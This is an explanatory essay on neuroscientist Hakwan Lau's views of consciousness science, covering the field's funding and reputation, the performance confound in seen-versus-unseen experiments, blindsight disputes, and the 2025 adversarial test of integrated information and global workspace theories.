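# Hakwan Lau on how consciousness science should be done and judged

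## What Lau wants from the field, and the 2019 statement on its maturity

Consciousness science is the part of psychology and neuroscience that tries to explain subjective experience, meaning what it is like to see a colour, hear a voice or feel a pain. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has worked in the field since the early 2000s and is one of its more outspoken internal critics. Lau's main complaint is that researchers often believe they have measured experience when they have measured perception and cognition in general. This complaint leads Lau to make demands about how the field should run itself, design experiments, test theories, and decide when to believe that an animal or an AI system is conscious.

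Lau directs the Center for Neuroscience Imaging Research at the Institute for Basic Science (IBS) in Suwon, South Korea, and arrived there in September 2024, according to IBS's *Hakwan Lau, Bio*. Lau was previously a professor at Columbia University and the University of California, Los Angeles, and then led RIKEN's *Laboratory for Consciousness* in Japan from 2021 to 2024.

### Basic concepts

Much of the evidence that responding to a stimulus is different from experiencing it came from neurological patients. In *A little history goes a long way*, LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) trace the modern field to research from the 1950s to the 1970s on people with amnesia, people whose surgeons had separated the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy, and people with damage to the visual cortex. Patients in each group could respond appropriately to things they denied seeing or, in amnesia, denied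 having seen before.

The visual cortex cases matter most to Lau's argument. In blindsight, a person with damage to the primary visual cortex reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet discriminates stimuli there better than chance. If such reports are accurate, good performance does not prove experience, but some philosophers doubt that they are. Phillips and Brown, in a review of Lau's 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, point out that a patient may have a weak experience and be cautious about saying "yes".

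The standard laboratory experiment on healthy people uses the same distinction. Researchers show an image so faintly or briefly that people report seeing it on some trials and not on others, then compare brain activity between the two sets of trials. This contrastive method aims to find the neural correlate of consciousness, which is the brain activity that goes with having an experience once researchers have removed every other difference between the trials. Removing those differences is hard. As Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues explain in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations* (2022), the comparison can also pick up activity that comes before the experience or follows from it, such as activity involved in making the report. Lau worries most about another difference, called the performance confound, which is that people may also be better at the task on the trials where they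 report seeing something.

Researchers also separate the contents of consciousness (seeing a face or not, while awake) from its states (being awake, asleep, under anaesthesia or in a coma). This distinction affects who gets funding.

Mudrik and colleagues (2025) describe a 2022 debate between proponents of four theories of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene presented global workspace theory, which holds that a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many cognitive systems at once, such as memory, planning and report. Victor Lamme represented local theories, which hold that the right activity in sensory areas is enough. Stephen Fleming spoke for higher-order theories, which hold that a perception becomes conscious only when the brain also represents that perception. Melanie Boly presented integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a system's integrated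 cause-effect structure, whatever the system does. Lau's own theory, perceptual reality monitoring, is related to higher-order theories.

### Data in place of authority

The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), whose annual meeting is the field's main conference, hosted that debate. In *20 Years of ASSC* (2017), Lau used the 2016 meeting in Buenos Aires to take stock of the organised field, which was then about two decades old. It had started with gatherings in Tucson, Arizona, in the mid-1990s, where the participants included two Nobel laureates, Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, and the physicist Roger Penrose. Their eminence drew attention to the subject. But some of those involved wanted a more conventional academic meeting centred on experimental work, and split off to form the ASSC.

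Lau first attended in 2002, as a "starry-eyed" student hoping that a wise senior scholar would point out a direction. Lau thought that by 2016 students no longer needed this guidance. They came with sophisticated experiments of their own and had little patience for speculative talks. Over coffee and late-night drinks, Lau kept hearing people dismiss a talk by saying it "should have been at Tucson". Anyone promoting a theory would now have to use evidence to persuade other people's students.

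Lau wanted consciousness science to follow the example of attention research, which had won mainstream acceptance in the 1980s and 1990s. Lau thought this would require researchers to work on tractable questions and stop pushing their own ideas prematurely, at the conference and in the popular media. Lau admitted to such indulgence too. Respectability also mattered for funding and jobs. Funders in the United States asked for more pilot data and safer ideas than those in Europe, and grants influenced faculty hiring. Several American colleagues told Lau that they did not bring their students to the ASSC because they feared it would hurt the students' careers.

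This is one person's impression of a conference, and Lau presents it as such. The essay shows the standard Lau wanted the field to meet, and why, but the talks that impressed Lau do not establish that data had displaced authority across the field.

### The 2019 statement

Two years later, Lau and 57 co-authors, led by the philosopher Matthias Michel, took similar worries to a wider audience. *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness* (Michel, Beck and colleagues, 2019), a four-page comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, set out what the field needed in order to grow. Dehaene, Lamme and Fleming all signed, so they agreed on a good deal about the state of the profession despite disagreeing about what consciousness is. Boly did not sign, and neither did Giulio Tononi, the originator of IIT. The signatories warn against mistaking their views for a complete consensus.

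Much of their case for support is medical. Doctors already accept that consciousness research is relevant to patients in vegetative or minimally conscious states after brain injury. Michel and colleagues want psychiatry to take the same interest, because how a patient feels matters as much to the outcome of treatment as physiological symptoms do. Their best example is anxiety, where researchers disagree over whether targeting the amygdala, a brain structure long associated with fear, is the most effective way to reduce the fear a patient feels. A treatment could calm the body without changing that feeling. Pain research has already shifted as they would like, from studying the mechanisms of harmful stimulation to studying what mediates felt pain. In schizophrenia, explicit and implicit processing seem to be impaired differently. Michel and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which theory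 guides treatment and clinical results help correct the theory.

This argument is sensible wherever treatment aims to change how someone feels. The comment names no established psychiatric treatment that consciousness research had produced, so in 2019 the benefit was still mostly a promise.

Between 2007 and 2017, 0.25% of all European Research Council grants went to projects on consciousness. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the proportion was a tenth of that. One might have expected the American share to be larger, since the NIH funds biomedical and health research while the European council funds every discipline. But without the number of applications, it is unclear whether American reviewers turned consciousness projects down or researchers had stopped submitting them.

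The consciousness research that the NIH funded was mostly about states. Several major grants had gone to studies of what separates sleep from wakefulness, or anaesthesia from coma. Researchers working on the contents of consciousness had more trouble getting funded, which Michel and colleagues blame on a common misconception that research on attention, memory and perception already covers the topic. Lau considers this division of the money unfortunate. In the 2017 essay he took up a point that the philosopher Ned Block had raised at the conference. An awake person is more conscious than an anaesthetised one but also has more thoughts and memories, so comparing the two cannot easily separate experience from cognition. Studies of states are useful in the clinic, but careful experiments within one sense, such as vision, are better for testing theories. American public funders seemed least inclined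 to support those experiments.

Lau's CV, last updated in October 2024, fits the pattern. It lists two NIH grants of about $1.25 million each, titled "The Neural Basis of Metacognition" and "Treating Phobia with Multivoxel Neuro-Reinforcement". The grants with "consciousness", "awareness" or "unconscious" in the title all came from private foundations, and the largest was under $270,000. One researcher's grants prove little, and titles are chosen partly to appeal to funders.

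The signatories suspect that jobs depend on funding. Neuroeconomics and social neuroscience are about as young as consciousness science, yet they had seen many more job openings. Universities "understandably" do not want to create posts in a subject that looks unfundable, and young researchers then move to better-funded topics.

Private money could fill the gap, and the comment lists foundations that support the field, including the Templeton Foundation and the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation. The signatories welcome such funders but are somewhat nervous about them. They want experts to review proposals through open peer review, instead of funders relying on recommendations from personal contacts. This is difficult in a small field, because the people who know enough to judge a proposal are often friends or rivals of the applicant. Popular articles about consciousness add to the difficulty because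 they focus more on the grandeur of the problem than on current experiments, so a donor who relies on them may form a poor idea of which work is sound.

Michel and colleagues warn funders against putting too much into attempts to pin down "a complete, universal theory of consciousness beyond what can be tested empirically". Their example of a "mysterious and untestable" claim is the panpsychist view that an inactive set of logic gates could be conscious. They don't name a theory, but IIT is an obvious candidate, since on that theory consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, which an idle circuit still has. They concede that such projects may have intellectual merit and that claims that look far-fetched now may prove plausible later, but they are concerned with priorities when money is short. They would rather judge theories partly by their clinical applications. This is a useful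 but imperfect test, because a brain measure could help doctors sort patients correctly while tracking general cognitive function rather than experience.

The comment is about the conditions for a healthy field, and it would be a mistake to read Lau's later positions into it. It mentions machines once as possible subjects of consciousness, in a list that also includes anaesthetised patients, infants and other animals, and it does not mention the performance confound. Gomez-Marin and Arnau (2020), in *The False Problem of Consciousness*, call the comment "a political statement" about funding and deny that it is a conceptual or experimental contribution. That is a fair description. Their own quarrel is with the idea that the brain produces consciousness, which the field mostly takes for granted.

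### What researchers said about their own field

The signatories wrote that an informal online survey agreed with many of their observations. Nine of the survey's ten authors, Lau included, also signed the comment, so the survey is not independent support. For *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, Michel, Fleming and colleagues (2018) advertised their questions on social media for a little over two weeks in early 2018 and received 249 responses. They classed 106 respondents as experts because they had either attended the ASSC or published more than five papers on consciousness.

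Most respondents (78%) agreed that the field was making progress. But 34% thought it less rigorous than other parts of neuroscience and only 8% thought it more rigorous, with no significant difference between experts and outsiders. Michel and colleagues give a more alarming figure in an alternative abstract, where they say that around 80% of the 42% "who knew about the situation" found the field less rigorous. This appears to be the same result with everyone who did not choose "more" or "less" left out, since 34 and 8 make 42.

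The comparison with social neuroscience is more surprising.

| Respondents' view of consciousness science | Against other neuroscience subfields | Against social neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Less rigorous | 34% | 10% |
| More rigorous | 8% | 33% |
| Harder to fund | 36% | 31% |
| Harder to find a job in | about half | 41% |

Respondents who compared the two fields tended to rate consciousness science as more rigorous, but still thought its researchers had more trouble finding funding and jobs. A reputation for weak methods therefore cannot fully explain that difficulty. These are perceptions, however, and the survey did not check them against hiring records or grant decisions.

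Of all respondents, 28% chose global workspace theory as the most promising. The most common choice among non-experts was IIT, at 22%. Michel and colleagues suspect that heavy promotion of IIT in the popular media explains the difference, though they allow that its mathematics may have impressed people. The survey did not test what influenced respondents' choices, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

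The survey has other weaknesses, most of which its authors concede. The respondents selected themselves, nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, and illusionism (the view that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion) was not among the listed options. The authors reply that a bias shared by the whole sample should largely cancel out when they compare experts with non-experts. That holds only if the bias is the same in both groups. An expert who follows the authors on Twitter may have come to the survey by a very different route from a member of the public who enjoys reading about consciousness.

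Francken and colleagues surveyed a better-defined group, 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the ASSC in 2018 or 2019. They asked about each of ten theories separately, so a respondent could call several of them promising, and most did. Predictive processing, which treats perception as the brain's prediction of its sensory input, came first with 61%. Global workspace theory followed with 58%, higher-order theories with 54%, IIT with 45% and local recurrency theory, Lamme's version of the local view, with 39%. The 58% for global workspace theory is not comparable with the earlier 28%, because the questions were different. Francken and colleagues also did not define "promising". They suggest that predictive processing may have benefited from being new, because it had had less time to fail a test. Their sample was self-selected, and they do not claim that it represents the whole field.

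### Is the trouble social?

In *A socio-historical take on the meta-problem of consciousness* (2019), Lau and Michel went on to explain how a vicious cycle had put the field in this position. Because consciousness was a taboo subject, the scientists who took it up tended to be famous and secure, often near the end of their careers, and could speculate at little risk to themselves. Their standing attracted admirers from outside the field, who gained visibility by praising them and had little reason to check their claims. Peer review weakened, public funders stayed away, and ordinary scientists concluded that the subject was best avoided. Lau and Michel's main example is John Eccles, a Nobel laureate who moved from careful work on the synapse to the proposal that mental effort acts on the brain in a way analogous to the probability fields of quantum mechanics.

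Lau and Michel propose taking on smaller questions, such as why a particular brain area is active only when a person is conscious of the stimulus, or why people fail to report an image when another quickly follows it. They compare this to the history of biology, where the feeling that life was inexplicable faded as scientists worked out heredity, homeostasis and other manageable problems, without anyone solving "life" all at once.

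Lau and Michel chose the historical cases to illustrate the model, and they accept that these examples do not describe the whole field. For contemporary support they cite the 2018 survey and the 2019 comment, both of which they helped write. The survey does not fit the model perfectly, though. In the model, poor rigour helps drive funding away, but the survey's respondents saw consciousness science as harder to fund than a field they considered no more rigorous. A lingering taboo would explain that better than poor rigour would.

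Phillips and Brown raise a more basic doubt. They suggest that consciousness science may have a poor reputation because its subject is hard to study with the available methods, and not merely for social reasons. The survey by Francken and colleagues gives this some support. About 61% of respondents thought that experience includes more than a person can cognitively access, which leaves a large minority unpersuaded on a point close to the definition of the subject. Respondents' favourite measure of conscious perception was to ask people whether they had seen the stimulus, but the answer depends partly on how willing someone is to say "yes". More grants and fairer peer review would not remove that difficulty. Phillips and Brown acknowledge that Lau knows the methodological problems well, but he thinks experimenters can overcome them.

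## Designing an experiment that isolates experience

In the 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, Lau lists the ways that comparing seen and unseen stimuli can mislead. Phillips and Brown note in their review, for example, that the stimuli may differ between the two conditions, or that brain activity may differ because people said, or merely thought, that they saw something. Lau thinks researchers do least about the performance confound, which concerns performance capacity. This is how well a person can detect or discriminate a stimulus, whether or not they experience it.

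### The performance confound

Suppose an experimenter flashes a square or a diamond, asks a person which it was, and then asks whether they saw it. Some flashes produce a stronger signal in the visual system than others, because attention drifts and neurons are noisy. A strong signal makes the person more likely both to say "seen" and to name the right shape. If the experimenter subtracts brain activity on the unseen trials from activity on the seen trials, the difference therefore includes activity that goes with better processing as well as activity that goes with experience.

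Brain activity can track performance even when people report seeing nothing. In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, a brain-imaging study from 2021, some people were better than others at discriminating images they reported as invisible. In those people, visual areas that respond to objects, faces and places held more information about the image's category. Researchers who make the ordinary comparison of seen with unseen images could easily pick up the same activity and attribute it to consciousness.

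Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, reject the idea of avoiding the problem by calling a stimulus unconscious only when people do no better than chance on it. One counterexample is blindsight, in which people can do better than chance on stimuli they say they don't see. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco point out in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that experience can also occur without successful performance. Someone who hallucinates, for example, has an experience without a stimulus to discriminate. Chance performance also makes a poor control condition, because if people guess on the unseen trials and are nearly always right on the seen ones, the performance gap is about as large as it can be.

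Lau uses people's reports to measure experience and wants experimenters to equalise performance across conditions, at whatever level. This matched-performance design still depends on people's willingness to say "seen".

### A worked example

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell stimuli apart from how willing they are to give a certain answer. It assumes that each stimulus produces an internal signal, which varies from trial to trial because of noise. The person compares this signal with a cut-off called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signals for two stimuli, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

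The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the signals for a diamond and a square are normally distributed with means −d′/2 and +d′/2 and a variance of 1. The person answers "square" if the signal is above 0 and "diamond" if it is below, and says "seen" if the signal is further than *c* from 0. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), and the proportion of "seen" reports is Φ(d′/2 − *c*) + Φ(−d′/2 − *c*).

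| Case | d′ | "Seen" criteria | Correct | "Seen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | ±1 | 69% | 38% |
| Better signal | 2 | ±1 | 84% | 52% |
| Looser criteria | 1 | ±0.5 | 69% | 66% |

Raising d′ increases both accuracy and "seen" reports, so performance confounds a comparison of the first two cases. Sorting the trials of a single case by report does not remove the confound. At the starting point, people are right on 82% of the trials they call seen and 61% of those they call unseen, although the stimuli and the criteria stay the same.

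Loosening the criteria while holding d′ at 1 produces equal accuracy and different reports, which is the pattern Lau is looking for. But the results would be the same whether the person now experiences more or has just become less cautious about saying "seen". Most of the disputes below stem from this ambiguity.

Criteria also affect ordinary contrastive studies. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025), Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues ran simulations in which cautious criteria produced larger neural effects than liberal ones. In two experiments with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, the results also depended on the criterion. Two laboratories could therefore report different sizes for a "neural correlate" because their volunteers differed in caution.

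### The 2006 experiment

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) looked for two conditions in which healthy people would be equally accurate but give different reports. They used metacontrast masking, in which a second figure appears shortly after the target, close against its outline, and makes the target harder to identify. As the delay between the two grows, accuracy first falls and then recovers, so the same accuracy can occur at two delays, one on each side of the dip.

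Volunteers judged whether the target was a square or a diamond and then said whether they had seen it or guessed. Accuracy was very similar at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at the shorter delay people were more likely to say they had guessed. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight", because awareness was reduced but not absent. Morales, Chiang and Lau put the difference at only about 10% of trials.

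Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, showed more activity at the longer delay in only one region, area 46 of the prefrontal cortex. The parietal cortex, further back in the brain, showed no significant difference even at a lenient statistical threshold. But when Lau and Passingham compared correct with incorrect trials, they found widespread activity, including in the parietal cortex. They suggested that some of the parietal activity that earlier studies had linked to consciousness might reflect performance instead.

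That suggestion is reasonable and shows why matching matters. But the prefrontal finding is better evidence than the lack of a parietal one, because a 10% difference in reports gives a scanner little to detect.

### Replications that disagree

Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco report that Maniscalco and Lau repeated the behavioural experiment in 2016 and found the same pattern. The replication supports the difference in reports but not the activity in area 46. FORRT's online record of replications lists it as the only replication of the 2006 paper and marks it as successful. Two other groups also reproduced the experiment but came to doubt what it meant.

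Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, reproduced the original result with 30 students. Accuracy was about the same at delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but "seen" reports were less common at the shorter delay. They noticed that at the short delay, target and mask fuse into one image, leaving four small black triangles from which a person can work out the shape, while at the long delay the shape itself is visible. Someone who inferred the shape from the triangles might well press "guessed".

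They then replaced the shapes with columns of dots and asked which side had a dot missing, so that people relied on the same cue at every delay. With 22 new observers, they found two pairs of delays with matched accuracy, and "seen" reports did not differ within either pair. This makes it plausible that the 2006 result arose because people had different visual experiences in the two conditions, rather than more experience in one. It does not prove that the triangles caused the original effect, since the dots also changed the task.

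A further experiment showed that "seen" reports depend on how the instructions are worded. When Jannati and Di Lollo asked people to press a button if they "think" they saw the target, instead of if they "actually" saw it, "seen" reports rose considerably but accuracy did not change.

Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, attribute the effect to response bias. In their replication, it disappeared when they measured performance with a two-alternative forced-choice task, in which a preference for one answer does not distort the score. It also disappeared when they varied the criterion for awareness, and when they derived bias-free measures of both performance and awareness from confidence ratings.

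These results are compatible with Maniscalco and Lau's, because people asked the questions from the 2006 study tend to reproduce its pattern of answers, and the pattern disappears under other measures. Lau could reply that a bias-free measure of awareness discards a real difference in experience if experience depends on a criterion. That reply does not work for the measure of performance, because if the effect disappears when performance is measured better, the two conditions may never have been properly matched.

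### Matching with other stimuli

Later researchers found ways to match performance without masks. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco explain that this is possible because accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to noise, while confidence often depends more on the absolute strength of the evidence. In their example, the signals for two stimuli have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. Doubling all three values leaves d′ at 2 and accuracy at 84%. But a person who reports high confidence whenever the signal is below −2 or above +2 will now do so on 52% of trials, up from 16%.

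Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau did this in 2015 with moving dots. They increased the number of dots but kept the proportion moving in the same direction constant. Accuracy stayed the same, but confidence rose. Samaha and colleagues got a similar result in 2016 and 2019 by raising the contrast of a striped pattern and of the visual noise around it by the same factor.

These designs are easier to adapt than metacontrast masking, but they measure confidence, which is a less direct guide to experience than asking people what they saw. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco defend confidence ratings by arguing that people usually feel surer when they see clearly. The stimuli also differ physically between conditions, so a difference in brain activity might reflect contrast or the number of dots. They admit that matching performance almost certainly creates a difference somewhere else, and recommend "triangulation",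 planning a set of experiments together. A result that held across changes in mask timing, contrast and dot density would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

### Correcting the data afterwards

Removing the effect of performance mathematically would be easier than matching performance. Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim tried this in a 2009 EEG experiment. People looked for a small square of tilted lines in one of four quadrants, chose a quadrant, and said whether they had seen the target or guessed. The researchers compared only the trials on which people chose correctly, so accuracy was 100% for both seen and unseen targets.

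This matches accuracy without matching performance capacity, because some correct answers on unseen trials are lucky. Lamy and colleagues estimated how many. Suppose, for example, that people choose wrongly on 60 of 100 unseen trials. A guess among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right, so 60 wrong answers imply that about 20 of the 40 correct ones were luck. The researchers assumed that brain activity on lucky trials resembles activity on incorrect ones, and subtracted the lucky trials' contribution. A large brain wave about 300 to 650 milliseconds after the stimulus still differed between seen and unseen trials, and they took it to reflect conscious processing. Dehaene praised the study for "a perfect control".

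Morales, Chiang and Lau disagree because the correction assumes a high-threshold model, in which the brain either processes a target successfully or fails to process it at all. Under this model, nobody should see a target and still put it in the wrong place, apart from occasional slips. Yet this happened on 11% of trials with short exposures and 3.9% with long ones, while researchers normally put slips at 1% or less. The model also predicts that hits should rise in a straight line with false alarms as people become more willing to say "yes", but vision experiments typically find a curve, as signal detection theory predicts.

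If signals vary continuously, removing lucky guesses leaves most of the gap in signal strength between seen and unseen correct trials. In the starting case of the worked example, the signal's average distance from 0 is 1.64 on trials that are seen and correct, 0.50 on trials that are unseen and correct, and 0.42 on trials that are unseen and wrong. The luck correction raises the 0.50 to only about 0.64. Morales, Chiang and Lau found the same problem in a simulation of 10,000 trials. They gave the simulated brain wave an early part that grew with signal strength and a late part that appeared only on "seen" trials. A good correction should have left just the late part, but Lamy and colleagues' method also left much of the early part.

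Morales, Chiang and Lau propose instead to scale up the activity on unseen trials before subtracting it, multiplying it by the ratio of average signal strengths, which is about 3.3 in the worked example. This isolated the late part of the wave in the simulation, but the simulation relied on the same assumptions as the method, including that brain activity rises in proportion to the internal signal. They acknowledge that little is known about whether real EEG data behave this way. The correction also does not remove activity that follows from seeing something, such as holding it in memory. They conclude that the best method so far is still to match performance in the experiment itself.

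### Is performance part of experience?

Matching performance makes sense only if performance is separate from what is being studied. Phillips and Brown explain the worry that it isn't with an analogy to fame. Nobody comparing two people's fame would "control" for how many strangers recognise them, because fame consists of being recognised.

Lau and Michel both anticipated this objection. Michel calls the confound "signal strength", meaning how well the perceiver can discriminate a stimulus. Both illustrate the objection with height. Comparing only people with equally long bones would be an absurd way to find out whether height helps at basketball. They answer that performance and experience are not tied together as bone length and height are. Blindsight separates performance from experience, so they cannot be the same thing.

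In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that this answer is too quick. He points out that height can also vary while bone length stays the same. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning, because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. But comparing how well the same people play basketball in the morning and at night would be a bad way to study the effects of height, because it would discard nearly all the variation in height and add time of day as a confound. Similarly, some energetic people are not sociable, but energy is one facet of extraversion, so a researcher who controlled for energy would remove part of extraversion.

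Schwitzgebel applies this to global workspace theory. On that theory, being able to discriminate a content may be part of its being broadcast, and so part of its being conscious. Matching performance would be safe only if the theory were false, so it would be circular to use the results as evidence against the theory.

Schwitzgebel is right that a dissociation does not by itself make performance a confound. The charge of circularity is weaker, because global workspace theory allows discrimination without consciousness. Morales and Lau (2018) describe the theory in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness* as including an unconscious stream of processing that people can use when forced to answer. A supporter of the theory could therefore accept that two conditions may match in accuracy but differ in broadcast.

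The objection still limits what a matched experiment can show. Overcontrol tends to hide differences, so it is a poor explanation for a difference in brain activity that remains after matching. But when no difference remains, the experimenter may have removed part of the effect along with the confound. Lau and Passingham's doubts about parietal activity rest partly on such a null result. Schwitzgebel's warning about new confounds also fits their experiment well, because Jannati and Di Lollo's triangles play the same role as the time of day.

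Michel also recommends a design that does not require equal performance. According to a summary of Michel's *Consciousness doesn't do that* (2026) that Michel approved, researchers should look for tasks on which experience and signal strength have opposite effects on performance. Persaud and Cowey found such a task with GY, a blindsight patient. They asked him to report where a stimulus had *not* appeared. In his blind field he did worse than chance, tending to choose the place where it had appeared, and he got worse as the contrast increased. A weak signal cannot explain this, because a stronger signal should have improved his performance.

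### Is blindsight unconscious?

Lau's replies depend heavily on blindsight, which Phillips considers degraded conscious vision. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. They base their case on low-contrast stimuli that are still or slow-moving.

Their best evidence is a matched-performance experiment that Persaud and colleagues, including Lau, published in 2011. The researchers made GY equally accurate in both fields by showing him weaker stimuli in his good field. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one, a much larger difference than in the 2006 experiment. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers in both fields, so he was not just more cautious about the blind one. But his high bets tracked his accuracy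 less well in the blind field.

Phillips replies that GY may have used a stricter criterion for "aware" in the blind field, because the experiences there were too odd to count as visual or because he expected to see nothing. Michel and Lau find this unlikely. Healthy people are bad at keeping separate criteria for different locations, and it is unclear why GY's expectations would affect his reports but not his bets. Still, GY knew which field was damaged, and being asked about awareness would prompt him to use that knowledge more than betting would.

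There is also evidence that GY's difficulty is not just caution. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, measured the patient's sensitivity separately from his criterion. Unlike healthy people, GY was more sensitive when forced to choose than when asked whether a stimulus was there. Phillips attributes this to an unstable criterion, which would make GY's sensitivity on the yes-or-no task look worse than it was. Michel and Lau answer that GY did not show this discrepancy for moving stimuli, which he sometimes reported being aware of. They suggest that his criterion was unstable for still stimuli because he had no experience to anchor it.

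This exchange arises from the ambiguity in the worked example. Michel and Lau distinguish a response criterion, which governs what people say, from a perceptual criterion, which determines whether sensory activity becomes an experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but this does not make people see faint elephants. Michel and Lau also cite illusions that show up as changes in criterion. In one, sounds change how many flashes people see, and the effect persists after training with feedback. They argue that if every criterion effect were only a change in what people say, two conditions with equal sensitivity could never differ in experience.

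This is a good argument against dismissing all criterion effects, but it does not show which kind of criterion explains GY's reports. Michel and Lau concede that single patients are rarely decisive, and that GY also has a small parietal lesion whose significance is unclear. They also concede that equal discrimination is arguably not enough, because people can tell two stimuli apart well and still be poor at detecting that either is there. This also applies to the 2006 experiment, in which Lau and Passingham matched how well people told squares from diamonds. That leaves open how well the same people could have detected either shape.

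## Judging a theory and the evidence offered for it

Consciousness science has many more theories than its experiments have ruled out. Counts vary. Seth and Bayne described 22 in 2022 and called them a selection, and Phillips and Brown note that this list omits a family of evolutionary theories they take seriously. Sattin and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, found 29 theories in 68 articles. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) report in *Consciousness science* that a later and much more inclusive review identified over 200 approaches. Lau's 2022 book uses a far smaller map, with the serious theories sorted into global and local ones, Lau's own between them, and IIT outside the mainstream.

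### Evidence that mostly confirms

Experiments have not shortened the list of theories, partly because few could have ruled one out. Yaron and colleagues built a database of over 400 experiments that bear on theories of consciousness. Cleeremans and colleagues report that only 15% of these challenged a theory. Researchers had designed 35% in advance to test a theory's predictions, and just 7% tested more than one theory. Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing theories of consciousness*, also found that most publications dealt with a single theory.

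The most awkward result in the database is that an experiment's methods are enough to predict which theory the researchers will say it supports, without knowing what they found. Suppose one laboratory asks people to report every image and looks for late activity in the frontal cortex, while another compares the complexity of brain activity in sleep and wakefulness. The first will probably get results that fit global workspace theory, partly because reporting uses frontal areas, and the second will probably get results that fit IIT. Both may do careful work and still use methods that are unlikely to favor the rival theory.

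### Lau's standard

In the 2017 essay on the ASSC, Lau wrote that it is good for a theory to explain known facts but more important to make new predictions. These should be nontrivial, clearly falsifiable, and not shared by rival theories. Researchers could then use them to decide between theories instead of collecting support for one. Someone also has to count the failures, which Lau called "tally-keeping". Lau wanted philosophers to help as referees, because a junior scientist who criticises a senior one may later need that person's approval for a paper or a grant.

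IIT and global workspace theory did not do well by this standard in 2016. At that year's meeting, even their proponents seemed to struggle to say what data would distinguish the two theories.

Lau had more specific doubts about IIT. One speaker presented data showing that brain connectivity was more complex in wakefulness than under anaesthesia, as IIT would suggest. But it was about equally complex with the eyes open or closed, although opening one's eyes greatly changes visual experience. Ned Block suggested that IIT might be a theory of cognition rather than consciousness. Tononi's group had also found that when people drive while listening to the radio, their brain connectivity looks like two separate networks. Lau asked whether IIT then implies that multitasking turns a person into two conscious entities. He thought it more plausible that only streams of cognition separate.

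A supporter of IIT can reasonably answer that these connectivity measures are a poor stand-in for integrated information, but then the anaesthesia result is not good evidence for IIT either.

### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, proponents of rival theories agree in advance on a study's design and predictions. Planning for one between IIT and global workspace theory began in 2018. Dehaene represented global workspace theory, and Tononi, Boly and the neuroscientist Christof Koch represented IIT. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues set out the predictions and methods in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023).

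Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* on 30 April 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They studied 256 people. They scanned 120 with fMRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients. Everyone watched for a few target images among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block some categories contained no targets, so the researchers could study people seeing images that did not matter to the task.

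| Question | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the image? | Mainly towards the back. The results agreed, but the proponents did not consider this test critical. | In the prefrontal cortex too. This held for the image's category but mostly failed for its orientation. |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. The results partly agreed. | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears. The second response was missing. |
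| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts. This failed. | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly. This failed on the planned measure but appeared on another. |

The researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using prefrontal electrodes. They could also use the electrodes at the back, but not the prefrontal ones, to tell which way a face was turned. This is a problem for global workspace theory, because people presumably experience the direction a face is turned, so the workspace should contain it.

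The lack of a response when the image disappeared is more damaging. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive recordings cannot explain the missing response, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared, and other areas responded when it disappeared.

IIT did better on duration, but the support was weak. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that tracked how long the image lasted, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even while the face was still visible. The sustained synchrony that IIT predicted did not appear. IIT's proponents attribute this to sparse electrode coverage of the early visual cortex, and one of the analyses of that area used only four patients. MEG does not have that limitation, and it also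 found only brief synchrony, although it locates activity less precisely.

Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results challenged both theories. The philosopher Tim Bayne (2023), writing about the first announcement of the findings, called them inconclusive. But that announcement, at a public event in New York in June 2023, looked more like a contest. According to Snaprud (2024), Mudrik showed the audience successful predictions in green boxes and failed ones in red, and IIT had the most green boxes.

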